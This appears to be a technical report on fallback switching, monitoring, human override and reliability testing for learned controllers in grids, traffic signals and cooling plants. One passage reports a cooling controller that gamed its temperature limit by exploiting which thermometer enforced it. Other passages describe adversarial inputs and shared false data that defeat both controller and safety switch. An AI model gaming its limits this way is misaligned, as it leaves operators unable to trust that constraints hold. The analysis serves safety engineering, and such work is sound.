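Looking further ahead makes the controller less likely to run out of safe actions but can't rule it out. Barrier functions and similar methods restrict the controller's actions, but they can't stop a lightning strike from taking out a line. The grid may then be in a state that the proof didn't cover, where no permitted action brings every line back within its limits. Designers therefore need to decide beforehand what the system does when its safety check rejects every option.

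## What takes over when a learned controller fails

A learned controller can crash, lose its sensor data or propose only actions that its safety check rejects. Traffic keeps arriving and customers keep using power, so something simpler has to take over. Whether it succeeds depends largely on how early it starts.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The standard design for replacing a failing learned controller is the Simplex architecture. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch that selects between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "admissible" if it breaks no limit, and "recoverable" if the simple controller could take over now and keep every later state within the limits too. The switch has to act while the state is still recoverable, which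 may be well before any alarm would sound.

Suppose a learned controller manages a line that can carry 100 megawatts, and the flow can rise by at most 4 megawatts per minute. The fallback is a local gas plant that takes 5 minutes to start and can then cover any further rise. The flow could rise by 20 megawatts in that time, so the fallback works only if the line is carrying 80 megawatts or less when control switches to it. If the switch happens at 95 megawatts, the flow could reach 115 before the plant is running.

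The switch must also allow for the time between its own checks. Let F be the present flow, L the limit, r the fastest possible rise, T the time the fallback needs and η the interval between checks. The rule is

switch if F > L − r × (T + η)

With one check per minute, the threshold is 100 − 4 × (5 + 1) = 76 megawatts. If the fallback were a battery that responds in 15 seconds, the threshold would be 95 megawatts. A slow fallback therefore has a drawback even if nobody ever needs it, because the learned controller has to hand over earlier.

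Most systems have many variables that affect one another. For these, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use a barrier function h, which in this case is positive only where the fallback can keep the system safe. The learned controller proposes an action u in state x, and the rule is

switch if ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

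Here ĥ is the predicted value of h at the next check, and λ is the largest error the prediction can have. In the line example, h is 80 − F. If the line carries 70 megawatts and the flow is rising by 4 megawatts per minute, ĥ is 6. If that prediction could be wrong by as much as 2, a margin of 4 remains and the learned controller stays in charge. The software also switches if the system could leave its normal operating range before the next check, because the error bound holds only inside that range. Damare and colleagues prove that, with these rules, a system that starts in a recoverable state stays safe, provided their model of it is right.

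Researchers tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network trained with reinforcement learning controlled the voltage of the solar panels' inverter, and the fallback was droop control, a simple proportional rule. To test the switch to the fallback, the researchers replaced the network with a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, droop control took over about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded its limit. The switch can happen this late because droop control acts almost at once. In normal runs, the trained network settled the voltage faster than droop control (in 68 milliseconds instead of 102 in the simplest set-up), and the fallback was never needed.

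A separate rule decides when the learned controller may return. Damare and colleagues require enough margin to last for m more checks at the present rate of change:

h ≥ m × η × |rate of change of h|

If m = 10 and the flow on the line changes by 1 megawatt per minute, the flow would have to fall to 70 megawatts. Without this gap, control could switch back and forth every minute.

Switching to a fallback too early is safe but sacrifices performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that engineers who underestimate the region from which the system can recover lose much of the benefit they wanted from the learned controller. Alternatively, a filter can correct individual actions, but it can turn on and off repeatedly near a limit and wear out equipment. Live predictions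 of every reachable state may not finish in time. Jäger and colleagues instead prepare several fallbacks and map in advance the states from which each can recover. The switching decision took at most 4 milliseconds, but they tested it on a small robot whose state consists of two numbers. Mapping the recoverable states of a regional grid would be far harder.

Engineers also disagree about how much to verify. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school thoroughly verifies the fallback and the switch so that the complex controller doesn't need to be certified. Another assumes nothing about the fallback, so the switch has to check the fallback's actions too.

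### Fallbacks for junctions and for dispatch

A city or grid company usually has several simpler methods available, and they differ mainly in what they need in order to work.

| Sector | Fallback | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Actuated control | Working detectors at the junction | Little coordination with neighbouring junctions |
| Signals | Stored fixed plan | A clock | Timings may be years out of date |
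| Signals | Flashing lights | Power and working lamps | Junction handles much less traffic |
| Dispatch | Hold the last safe setting | Equipment that keeps its setting | Demand moves away from it |
| Dispatch | Return to the solver | Current grid data and some computing time | May be too slow, or find no solution |
| Dispatch | Pass to an operator | A trained person who is ready | Slow if the person must first work out what happened |

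Flashing is the right response when the conflict monitor detects conflicting greens, but it is a drastic response to a lost data link, because a stored plan or actuated control would keep most of the junction's capacity. Wang and colleagues also prepared for smaller failures in their Chattanooga trial of an optimiser. Their software checked that the signal controllers could accept each new set of timings before sending it, and used constant values based on past traffic where camera data were poor.

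Holding the last dispatch works only briefly. If demand rises by 4 megawatts per minute, a dispatch that matched demand at 6:00 is 60 megawatts short by 6:15. Holding is riskier for topology switching, because the controller may fail halfway through a sequence. The grid would then stay in an arrangement meant to be temporary, so the fallback needs instructions for finishing or undoing the sequence.

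Fallbacks also need maintenance, and a city may be tempted to stop updating its signal plans once it has bought a learned controller.

The handover itself can cause trouble. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) treats sudden transitions as one of the two main problems with Simplex and proposes blending the two controllers' outputs:

output = w × learned controller's output + (1 − w) × fallback's output

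Control of a power plant can pass to the fallback gradually by blending the two controllers' outputs and lowering w, the learned controller's weight, from 1 to 0. If the learned controller sets the plant to 120 megawatts and the fallback sets it to 80, four equal steps give 110, 100, 90 and 80. Blending delays the full effect of the fallback, so the switch has to act earlier. Jäger and colleagues add that two controllers with conflicting aims can cancel each other out. Traffic signals can't be blended because a light is either green or not. The signal controller has to finish the minimum green and the clearance time before it starts the stored plan.

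### Noticing that something is wrong

The simplest way to detect a controller that has stopped running is a heartbeat timer. The controller sends a short message at regular intervals, and equipment in the cabinet or substation starts the fallback if the messages stop. The timer has to run on that equipment because a crashed controller can't send an alert.

Engineers have to choose how many missed messages to tolerate. Suppose the controller sends one message per second and 1% are lost at random. A timer that tolerates no loss would trigger a false alarm about every 100 seconds. A timer that triggers only after three losses in a row would do so about every 12 days, but the fallback would not start until three seconds after the last message received. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, which makes three losses in a row more common than calculated here.

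A heartbeat shows only that the program is running. A policy that receives the same frozen camera image for an hour will still send its heartbeat messages on time, so engineers also need to check the inputs. A range check catches values far outside the training data, such as 300 vehicles in a lane that never held more than 40. It misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a motorway radar reporting high speed and high occupancy together.

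One way to catch such combinations is to train several networks and see whether they agree. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten networks on the same data from a building's cooling plant, each with different starting weights. The software kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread among the ten, u is the limit and α was 1. Suppose the water must be no warmer than 45°F and the networks predict 44 on average. With a spread of 0.5 the software keeps the action, but with a spread of 2 it rejects it. Agreement is only partial evidence, because all ten networks learned from the same sensors and can share the same mistake.

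If the fallback is a person, detection has to come much earlier. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a round of RTE's grid competition in which agents could warn an operator that they were likely to fail. A warning counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid failed, with the highest score at 35 minutes, because the operator needs time to study the problem. Each warning also used one unit of the operator's "attention budget", which held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units per day. This kept agents from warning all the time, though a simulated budget can't show how real operators would respond.

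### Lost connections in Manchester

Greater Manchester's trial of VivaCity's learned signal control shows how often a communications link can fail. Cameras at each junction sent counts to a cloud controller, which chose an action every 0.6 seconds and needed data less than 2 seconds old. According to VivaCity, Weaver Labs and TfGM, the project compared the public 4G network with a new private 5G network.

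| | Two junctions on 4G | One junction on 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with sensors online and delay acceptable | 97.2% and 95% | 60.8% |
| Typical delay from camera to cloud | 200–300 milliseconds | About 100 milliseconds when working |

The 5G network was faster but failed far more often. It provided usable data only 60.8% of the time, the equivalent of more than nine hours a day without it, and staff had to restart the network's core software by hand to restore the connection. The equipment had come online only weeks earlier and was still improving, so the figure is weak evidence of how mature 5G networks perform. Even on 4G, the better junction lacked usable data for the equivalent of 40 minutes a day.

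The failures on 4G sometimes affected every sensor at once. Twice in one week, the average delay rose above 2 seconds on every sensor at every junction for about half an hour. The project team suspected congestion on the public network but did not find the cause.

VivaCity, Weaver Labs and TfGM report that replacing a disconnected sensor's data with a fail-safe value kept the control system safe but greatly reduced its performance, because the system could no longer detect vehicles or pedestrians in the area that sensor covered. Signal engineers often assume that a vehicle is always waiting at a broken detector, so every road still gets a green light, even when no vehicle is waiting. Once several sensors are missing, the learned controller has lost its main advantage, and actuated control with wired detectors would probably do better.

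The project initially aimed mainly for low delay. By the end, the partners considered reliability more important and noted that any dependable private network might be enough. VivaCity also began training its controller with imperfect data.

### Data-centre cooling as a precedent

The best-documented case of layered fallback comes from data centre cooling. In 2016 DeepMind and Google built software that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators found the recommendations useful but too much work to carry out, so the companies let the software act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how, every five minutes, the software received data from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use within the safety limits.

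Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, which cover most of the methods above. The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked them again on arrival. The cloud software stayed in constant contact with the plant and was monitored continuously for broken limits. If it broke one, control moved automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to prevent sudden changes. Conventional rules were available as a backup, and operators could take over at any time.

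The account reports average energy savings of about 30% after nine months, compared with past performance. But it doesn't report how often the fallback acted or whether it ever failed, so it is better evidence that the design is sensible than that it is reliable.

In a follow-up study, Luo and colleagues used a similar algorithm to cool a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Conventional rules controlled each plant by default, and the learned controller could act only after an operator switched it on. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. The second case occurred because some of the 59 limits on its actions contradicted one another. After a manual shutdown, only a person could switch the learned controller back on.

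The experiment also tested the fallback thoroughly, though that was not its purpose. The learned controller and the conventional rules alternated daily for three months at each site, so staff knew that the rules still worked. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch from their comparison, because the previous controller's effects could last that long. The sites used 9% and 13% less energy under the learned controller than under the conventional rules, which engineers had retuned beforehand.

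Wider adoption has been slower than these results might suggest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from the two sites as coming from field experiments, not a broad rollout, and doesn't count Google's system as confirmed RL. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments lags behind the algorithms. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the best-known benchmark is still Google's 2016 figure of up to 40% less cooling energy. Errors in cooling are also easier to recover from than errors on a power grid, because water and air take minutes to warm up, while a power line can overload the moment another one fails.

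### When the policy, guard and fallback fail together

If the policy, the guard and the fallback each fail independently in one dangerous situation out of 100, all three fail together in one out of a million. But if a single fault defeats all three in one dangerous situation out of 1,000, the combined risk is about a thousand times higher, and improving any one layer hardly changes it.

A learned controller and its safeguards can fail together, most obviously because they share sensors. On Interstate 24, the policy and its guards used the same radar. Luo and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which two thermometers in a cooling plant disagreed by 2°F. The limit of 45°F applied to the thermometer on the main supply pipe, while each chiller used its own. The controller learned to set a chiller to 47°F, which still gave a reading of 45°F on the main pipe. This saved energy and stayed within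 the limit if the main thermometer was accurate. If that thermometer was reading low, the water was too warm, and neither the controller nor the check on its limits could have detected the problem.

In a power grid, the learned policy, the guard that checks its actions and the conventional solver that serves as its fallback may all use the same estimate of the grid's state, which control rooms compute from thousands of measurements. Suppose two lines supply a town with 120 megawatts and one has tripped, but an outdated message shows both in service. The software calculates that each line carries 60 megawatts, when the remaining line carries all 120. The policy therefore does nothing, the guard approves this, and switching to the solver doesn't help because it uses the same wrong estimate. A protection relay on the line would still detect the overload if its settings covered it, because it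 measures the current itself.

The layers can also share a computer, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that one fault in its operating system can then stop both the switch and the trusted controller. Simplex is safe only if both run in every control cycle. *S3A* (2012) describes moving them to a separate chip, where the switch monitors the main computer's behaviour as well as the physical equipment. In the microgrid test by Damare and colleagues, the neural network ran on a distant computer and its commands arrived one control period late. The switch ran beside the simulated equipment, so it could check each late command against the current state.

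A faulty update can affect many sites at once. Zhang and colleagues explain that all 67 controllers on Interstate 24 use the same policy, so an error in a new version could appear at every sign. Cities and grid companies can reduce this risk by updating a few sites first and keeping the old version ready. They also need to plan for many sites falling back together. If 10,000 home batteries each supply 5 kilowatts and all return to standby in the same second, the grid loses 50 megawatts. Gradual transfers with random delays would spread out the change.

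Manipulated data are a harder problem, because an attacker can look for the case that the designers missed. Damare and colleagues searched for altered inputs that would make their neural network propose an action from which droop control could not recover. They succeeded in at most 0.008% of attempts, and report that the switch acted in time. However, their proof assumes that the switch knows the true state of the grid, so it no longer applies if the same false data reach both the policy and the switch. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a forecaster for building cooling with a proven bound on how much any one corrupt reading can affect it, but such a bound gives much less protection if many readings are false at once.

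This risk has become more pressing because AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure increased in autumn 2026. The attackers use AI in these attacks, whether or not their targets do.

A fallback protects best against false data when it has its own instruments or needs none. A stored signal plan uses no traffic data, so false vehicle counts can't affect it, but an intruder with access to the signal controller could still change the plan.

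## Can operators override a learned controller in time?

Supporters of all four views promise that a person will be able to overrule the controller. For this to prevent harm, the person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to respond, and carry out the response. An override works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm

Whether operators can override a learned controller in time depends on how fast the grid or the traffic changes, and on how closely they were following events beforehand. Laws that require human oversight don't give them more time.

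### Four kinds of override

The strictest kind of operator control is approval of each action. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes how this would work for overloaded lines. A dispatcher follows the grid in five-minute steps and receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and the software's confidence in it. The dispatcher can accept it, ask for more information or look for a different action. Fuxjäger and colleagues' assistant produces recommendations in under three seconds, so nearly all of the delay comes from the person.

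With a veto, the software announces an action and carries it out unless somebody objects within a set time. If the operator is busy, the action goes ahead, whereas software that needed approval would wait. Suppose an operator looks at the screen every 10 minutes and needs one minute to understand a proposal. With a two-minute veto window and no alarm, the operator must look within the first minute, so the chance of stopping a bad action is 10%. An alarm for every proposal would help, but staff may ignore it if most proposals are harmless.

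Operators can also set limits in advance and let the controller choose within them, as staff on Interstate 24 do when they cap the speed at a sign. This takes no time during the event, but somebody has to foresee what could go wrong.

Finally, staff can switch the controller off. They only have to recognise that it is doing badly, which is often easier than working out the right action. But they need a fallback that works in the current situation, and switching off doesn't undo an action that has already taken effect.

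### How long people need

Grid operators often need several minutes just to act. Koster reports that redispatch requires lengthy communication between TenneT and outside companies, and that operators must coordinate even routine switching with people on site because it could endanger them.

This delay means that a learned controller has to hand over earlier. In the earlier example, the flow on a 100-megawatt line could rise by 4 megawatts per minute and the gas plant needed 5 minutes to start. An automatic switch had to act at 76 megawatts. If an operator needs 10 minutes to notice the problem and study it, the handover has to begin at 100 − 4 × (10 + 5) = 40 megawatts, when the line doesn't look overloaded.

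*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports two sessions in which TenneT operators explained their reasoning aloud. The day before, operators have time to compare plans but don't know exactly where congestion will occur. In real time they know where it is but have to act quickly. For an unplanned outage, the paper's proposed design gives the software less than five minutes to calculate a remedy, within limits that the operator sets. Operator approval is therefore easiest to fit in the day before, when forecasts are least certain.

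| Decision | Time available | Override that can work |
|---|---|---|
| New stored timings for a junction | Days | Approval |
| Next day's grid switching plan | Half an hour or more | Approval |
| Relieving a line after an outage | Often minutes | Approval of a prepared plan, or limits set in advance |
| Speed limits on 67 motorway signs | 30 seconds for all of them | Limits set in advance, switching off |
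| Frequency-control signals to power plants | A few seconds | Limits set in advance, switching off |
| Clearing a short circuit | About a tenth of a second | Limits set in advance |

A person who approved every speed limit on Interstate 24 would have less than half a second for each. But operators don't always need to override a controller as quickly as it makes decisions. If a learned controller chooses a poor green phase every minute, drivers lose time, but staff who switch it off after 20 minutes still prevent most of the day's delay. On the grid, a single wrong switching order can overload a line immediately. An operator with an off switch is therefore a much better safeguard against inefficient traffic signals than against dangerous grid switching.

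### Why watching is harder than controlling

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Marot and colleagues likewise suggest that constant supervision may be physiologically impossible, which is one reason they want grid software to warn operators. But alarms don't remove the need for supervision, because somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails.

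Supervisors also lose track of what is happening. People who control a process by hand know what they expect it to do next and how they plan to respond. Bainbridge notes that some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge. A supervisor who responds to a sudden alarm has to act without it.

Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it. For example, a learned controller might discharge a battery to hold the flow on a 100-megawatt line at 95 megawatts while demand rises by 30. An operator who watches only the line would see nothing unusual until the battery ran out and the flow jumped to 125.

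Operators' manual skills also fade without practice. An experienced operator can settle the process with a few well-timed adjustments, but someone out of practice may overcorrect and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have the same skills. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats the concern that unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what to look for and couldn't take over.

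Another difficulty is that companies often install software because it makes better decisions than their staff, then ask the staff to check those decisions. Swissgrid, for example, has automated its purchase of reserve power. Steiner writes that the real-time complexity exceeds what people can analyse, but also that operators regularly check the results. The operators can probably spot a purchase that makes an imbalance worse, but not one that costs slightly too much.

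Operators may also rely on advice too much, because doing so usually works. If a tool is wrong once in 500 cases, someone who accepts all its advice is right 99.8% of the time and saves a great deal of effort. Checking all the advice can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

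### Ohio, 2003: an hour without alarms

The two blackouts discussed here show how an override can fail, though neither involved a learned controller. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working shortly after 2:14 that afternoon, and nothing on the operators' screens showed the failure.

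Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's main lines sagged into trees and tripped. Outsiders called to report problems, but without alarms the operators didn't recognise how weak their grid had become. The failures began to spread uncontrollably soon after 4:05.

The operators thus had about an hour after the first of these lines tripped. The joint US–Canadian investigation concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had the authority and the time to do this, but they didn't know they needed to. An off switch for a learned controller would be just as useless to staff who believed everything was normal.

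### Spain and Portugal, 2025: about a minute

On 28 April 2025 the operators had much less time. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls that day's blackout the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. The timeline below combines the report's findings with Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
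| 12:03–12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators cut exports and reconnect lines, which calms the swings but raises voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising at many points, and large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts over the next 48 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
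| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Operators had 57 seconds from the start of the voltage rise before the first major disconnection, and 79 seconds before the two countries began to lose synchronism. One way to lower voltage was to connect shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, which Spanish operators switched by hand. They had disconnected some during the earlier swings, when voltage was low, and at 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. ENTSO-E found that operators could not connect the rest in time.

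Automatic equipment also contributed to the collapse. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when output fell, they absorbed less and voltage rose further. Protection systems then disconnected generators, some at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Automatic load shedding worked as intended, but it was designed mainly for falling frequency and couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

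The panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors. A simple rule that connects a reactor when voltage passes a threshold might be enough, so the blackout is a better argument for faster automation than for learned control.

The grid company disputes how much its equipment was to blame. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that the reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that some power plants should have provided. After the final report, the company said that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). Its technical argument is compatible with the panel's finding. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade, and both the unused reactors and better control at power plants could have increased those reserves.

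pv magazine reports that operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. The first significant voltage variations began at 10:30, two hours before the collapse. A display of that gap might have prompted operators to connect more reactors or ask power plants for more support while they still had time.

### Tests with TenneT's operators

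Viebahn and colleagues tested GridOptions with support from the EU project AI4REALNET. TenneT's eight senior operators each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four made no mistakes and needed no help, two had questions only about the substation diagrams, and two needed help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100.

Three of the eight operators then used the tool freely while the researchers recorded them. The three rated their workload at 0 out of 100 and the tool's usability at about 92. The researchers had chosen two of them for doing especially well on the first tasks, so the whole group might have given less favorable ratings.

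The recordings also show that operators sometimes skipped the substation diagram because they already knew which switches a plan would move. This is efficient for people who know the grid well, but operators who learn the job with GridOptions may not develop the same knowledge, which was Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators.

The test included no bad advice, and the researchers acknowledge that greater stress could also change the results.

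AI4REALNET has prepared broader tests. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which summarizes the project's progress up to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios. The project has software that simulates cyberattacks and failures, and procedures for measuring trust and workload. The summary gives no results from human participants, but the project runs until March 2027, according to Bessa. The project covers electricity, railways and air traffic, but not road traffic.

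A direct test of override would mix faulty recommendations with good ones and measure how many of the faulty ones operators catch, and how quickly. If eight operators each saw five faulty recommendations and together caught 36 of the 40, the detection rate would be 90%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The margin would be wider if some operators were consistently better than others. Researchers could repeat the test after several hours of uneventful monitoring to see how much attention had declined.

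### Who may override, and what to record

At TenneT, regional operators handle simpler problems within set procedures, and senior operators take over complex ones. Koster explains that operators' authority over power producers depends on the state of the grid. Normally, operators can ask a producer to reduce output and, if it refuses, pay it to do so. In an emergency, they can order the change without consent. An operator who rejects a controller's plan may therefore need somebody else's agreement to carry out a different one.

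Overriding is usually simpler at a junction, where staff can order another signal plan or switch the signals to flashing.

Published accounts give little indication of how often operators override automated systems. Steiner doesn't report how often Swissgrid's operators cancel an automatic purchase. A useful log would record when the problem became visible, what the controller proposed, when the operator intervened and what happened next. Software should collect most of this because, as Bainbridge points out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators could add a short reason for intervening. The investigation of the 2025 blackout shows why good records matter. Several plant owners had no fault records that could explain earlier disconnections, and the panel couldn't determine the cause of some of them.

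Some overrides have nothing to do with a bad decision by the controller, so the reason for each one matters. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. She links this to the value people place on their skill and to their need to know they can take over.

A traffic agency can also switch a system off permanently. Some American agencies have done this with conventional adaptive signals, often because detectors failed, maintenance cost too much or too few employees understood the system. An agency can be unable to keep a system working well even when the signals are safe and the control method is sound.

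Learned control could face similar pressures. For the master's dissertation *Smart Transportation and Signalisation in Manchester*, Avtan interviewed two transport officials about the city's AI-controlled junctions. Equipping one junction with 11 sensors and the necessary software cost about £60,000, and maintenance costs about £500 a year per sensor, or £5,500 for the junction. One official said that it was hard to match short-term funding with benefits that take years to appear, and that funders may see the technology as experimental.

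Conventional adaptive systems such as SCOOT need upkeep too. Avtan cites a claim by VivaCity, which supplies the learned system, that SCOOT's performance can fall by up to 30% over time unless engineers recalibrate it by hand. VivaCity has an interest in making SCOOT look expensive, and a city that can't afford recalibration may also struggle to maintain 11 sensors at each junction.

### Governing by limits set beforehand

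Supporters of automation reply that people can stay in control without intervening in every decision, by deciding in advance which equipment the software may use, how heavily it may load each line and when it must stop. In the design by Koster and colleagues, an operator can fix the arrangement of some substations and let the software optimise the rest. The software repeats its calculations as forecasts change and alerts the operator if the plan no longer stays within its limits.

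This is the most convincing answer for decisions that leave people no time, but the limits must leave enough room for a response. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, above the usual European maximum of 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so at Spain's limit they had a margin of 5 kilovolts at most. If voltage rises by 15 kilovolts per minute, that margin lasts 20 seconds. Starting from 420 kilovolts, they would have had 60 to 80 seconds before they could disconnect, which is plenty of time for an automatic reactor switch but still not much for a person.

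Operators also need rules for relaxing a limit. Koster reports that they sometimes let lines carry up to 120% of the load allowed under the N-1 rule for a short time, accepting that a failure could then cause an overload. They consider the equipment, since overhead lines cool better than underground cables. A learned controller with a hard limit at 100% would lack this flexibility. If staff can raise the limit, the company has to decide who may do so and for how long, and make sure the limit is reset afterwards.

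### Keeping people able to take over

Limits set in advance reduce the number of emergencies that operators have to handle, so they get less practice. Suppose 40 operators share 1,000 interventions a year, or 25 each. If software takes over all but 0.5% of them, the five that remain are probably among the hardest, and each operator handles one about every eight years.

Bainbridge therefore suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Operators can learn how a process behaves on a basic simulator, but they need a realistic one and frequent practice to learn to react quickly. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, they also need to practise general ways of diagnosing problems. She considered practice insufficient for failures that develop within seconds. A process that can fail this quickly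 needs a reliable automatic response, and she argued that nobody should build it if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Grid operators could practise safely by preparing their own next-day plan before they see the software's. This would keep their planning skills in use, and comparing the two plans might reveal errors in either. A city could run its signals on stored plans for a few quiet hours each month, which would also test the fallback. Neither exercise prepares operators for a fast emergency, so they would still need simulator training with false sensor readings, failed alarms and plausible but wrong advice.

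Some of this training has to involve several organisations. According to Power Magazine, the panel on the 2025 blackout recommends that grid companies and power producers hold regular joint emergency drills and practise restoring power together at least every three years. Air traffic control also depends on people who must act quickly, and it faces similar choices about AI. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends protecting controllers' expertise and training them in the strengths and limitations of AI systems.

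## How much testing justifies a transfer of authority?

Where people can't step in fast enough, a city or grid company has to rely on what it learned about the controller beforehand. Testing is the obvious way to learn this, but even a long test without failures is weak evidence that rare failures won't happen.

### Thirty years without a failure

Suppose serious failures occur independently, at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that a controller runs for n hours without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn reaches about 3. After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

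r < 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one serious failure in ten years (87,600 hours), a controller must run for 3 × 87,600 = 262,800 hours without a failure, or 30 years at one site. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 47 years. One year without a failure supports only a rate below three failures a year, because a controller that failed every four months on average would still have a 5% chance of running that long without failing.

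Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation for aircraft software allowed to fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114 years to appear. Traffic signals and redispatch seldom need such high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject a single numerical limit for all software because the evidence engineers can collect varies by system.

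The testing time needed also depends on what a failure would do. If the worst result is 20 minutes of longer queues, a city might tolerate one failure a month, and three months without one would be enough. A flawed policy can repeat its mistake at every site that runs it, whereas a human operator's occasional mistake happens in one control room. This is a reason to test a learned controller for longer, though supporters of faster adoption can fairly complain of a double standard, since nobody asks a new grid operator for 30 years without a mistake.

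### Why millions of decisions count for less

Thirty junctions running for one year also add up to 30 years, but the formula can count them the same as 30 years at one junction only if the junctions fail independently. Suppose a controller fails in ice storms, which hit the city about once a decade. Thirty years at one junction would have a 96% chance of including at least one storm, compared with only about 10% for one year at 30 junctions in the same city.

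Counting decisions instead of hours doesn't help either. The learned controller on Interstate 24 made about 70 million decisions in its first year. If none had been dangerous, the formula would put the rate of dangerous decisions below one in 23 million. At 190,000 decisions a day, that still allows up to one every four months, the same limit the formula gives for a year without a dangerous decision. The decisions are also far from independent, because speed limits chosen 30 seconds apart rely on 90-second radar averages that largely overlap.

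Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe this kind of dependence with two numbers. One is x, the share of runs that fail. The other is λ, the probability that another failure follows a failed run. After a successful run, the probability of a failure is then

(1 − λ)x / (1 − x)

Suppose the failure rate, x, is 1 in 10,000. If the runs are independent, the chance of 30,000 successes in a row is 5%. If λ, the chance that a failure is followed by another failure, is 0.99, failures come in bursts of about 100, and a new burst starts only about once in a million runs. The chance of 30,000 successes in a row is then 97%, so that record is almost no evidence against this failure rate.

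Salako and Zhao also find that more clean tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. In one example, an assessor starts out 75% sure that the software fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first and then falls, because a long run of successes makes it more plausible that the tests were too easy or that the program checking the results missed some failures. This is a worst-case analysis, and real assessors may have reasons to be less suspicious. Engineers could reduce the doubt by checking whether the same tests catch a deliberately faulty controller.

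### Shadow mode and replayed incidents

Shadow mode tests a controller on real inputs at no risk, and engineers can run it at many sites at once. They can also count the proposals that the safety guard would have rejected. Shadow mode is already common practice. The Interstate 24 team used it before each release, and Eurelectric, the European electricity industry association, lists it as a step in introducing an AI assistant for grid operators.

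In shadow mode, the policy never has to deal with the results of its own choices, because the existing controller still runs the signals. Suppose the policy tends to neglect a side street. The existing controller keeps clearing that street's queue, so each proposal to give the main road a little more green looks reasonable. The long queue would appear only once the policy was in control. A month in shadow mode is therefore a large number of separate one-step tests, which provide much less evidence than a month of control.

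Replaying past incidents tests the controller in conditions that an ordinary month wouldn't include. But a region may have only a few well-recorded serious incidents, and a controller that avoids a recorded disaster may create a different one. The simulator then has to predict equipment behaviour that nobody observed. In a replay of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, for instance, engineers would have to guess why some power plants disconnected, because the investigators couldn't determine the cause.

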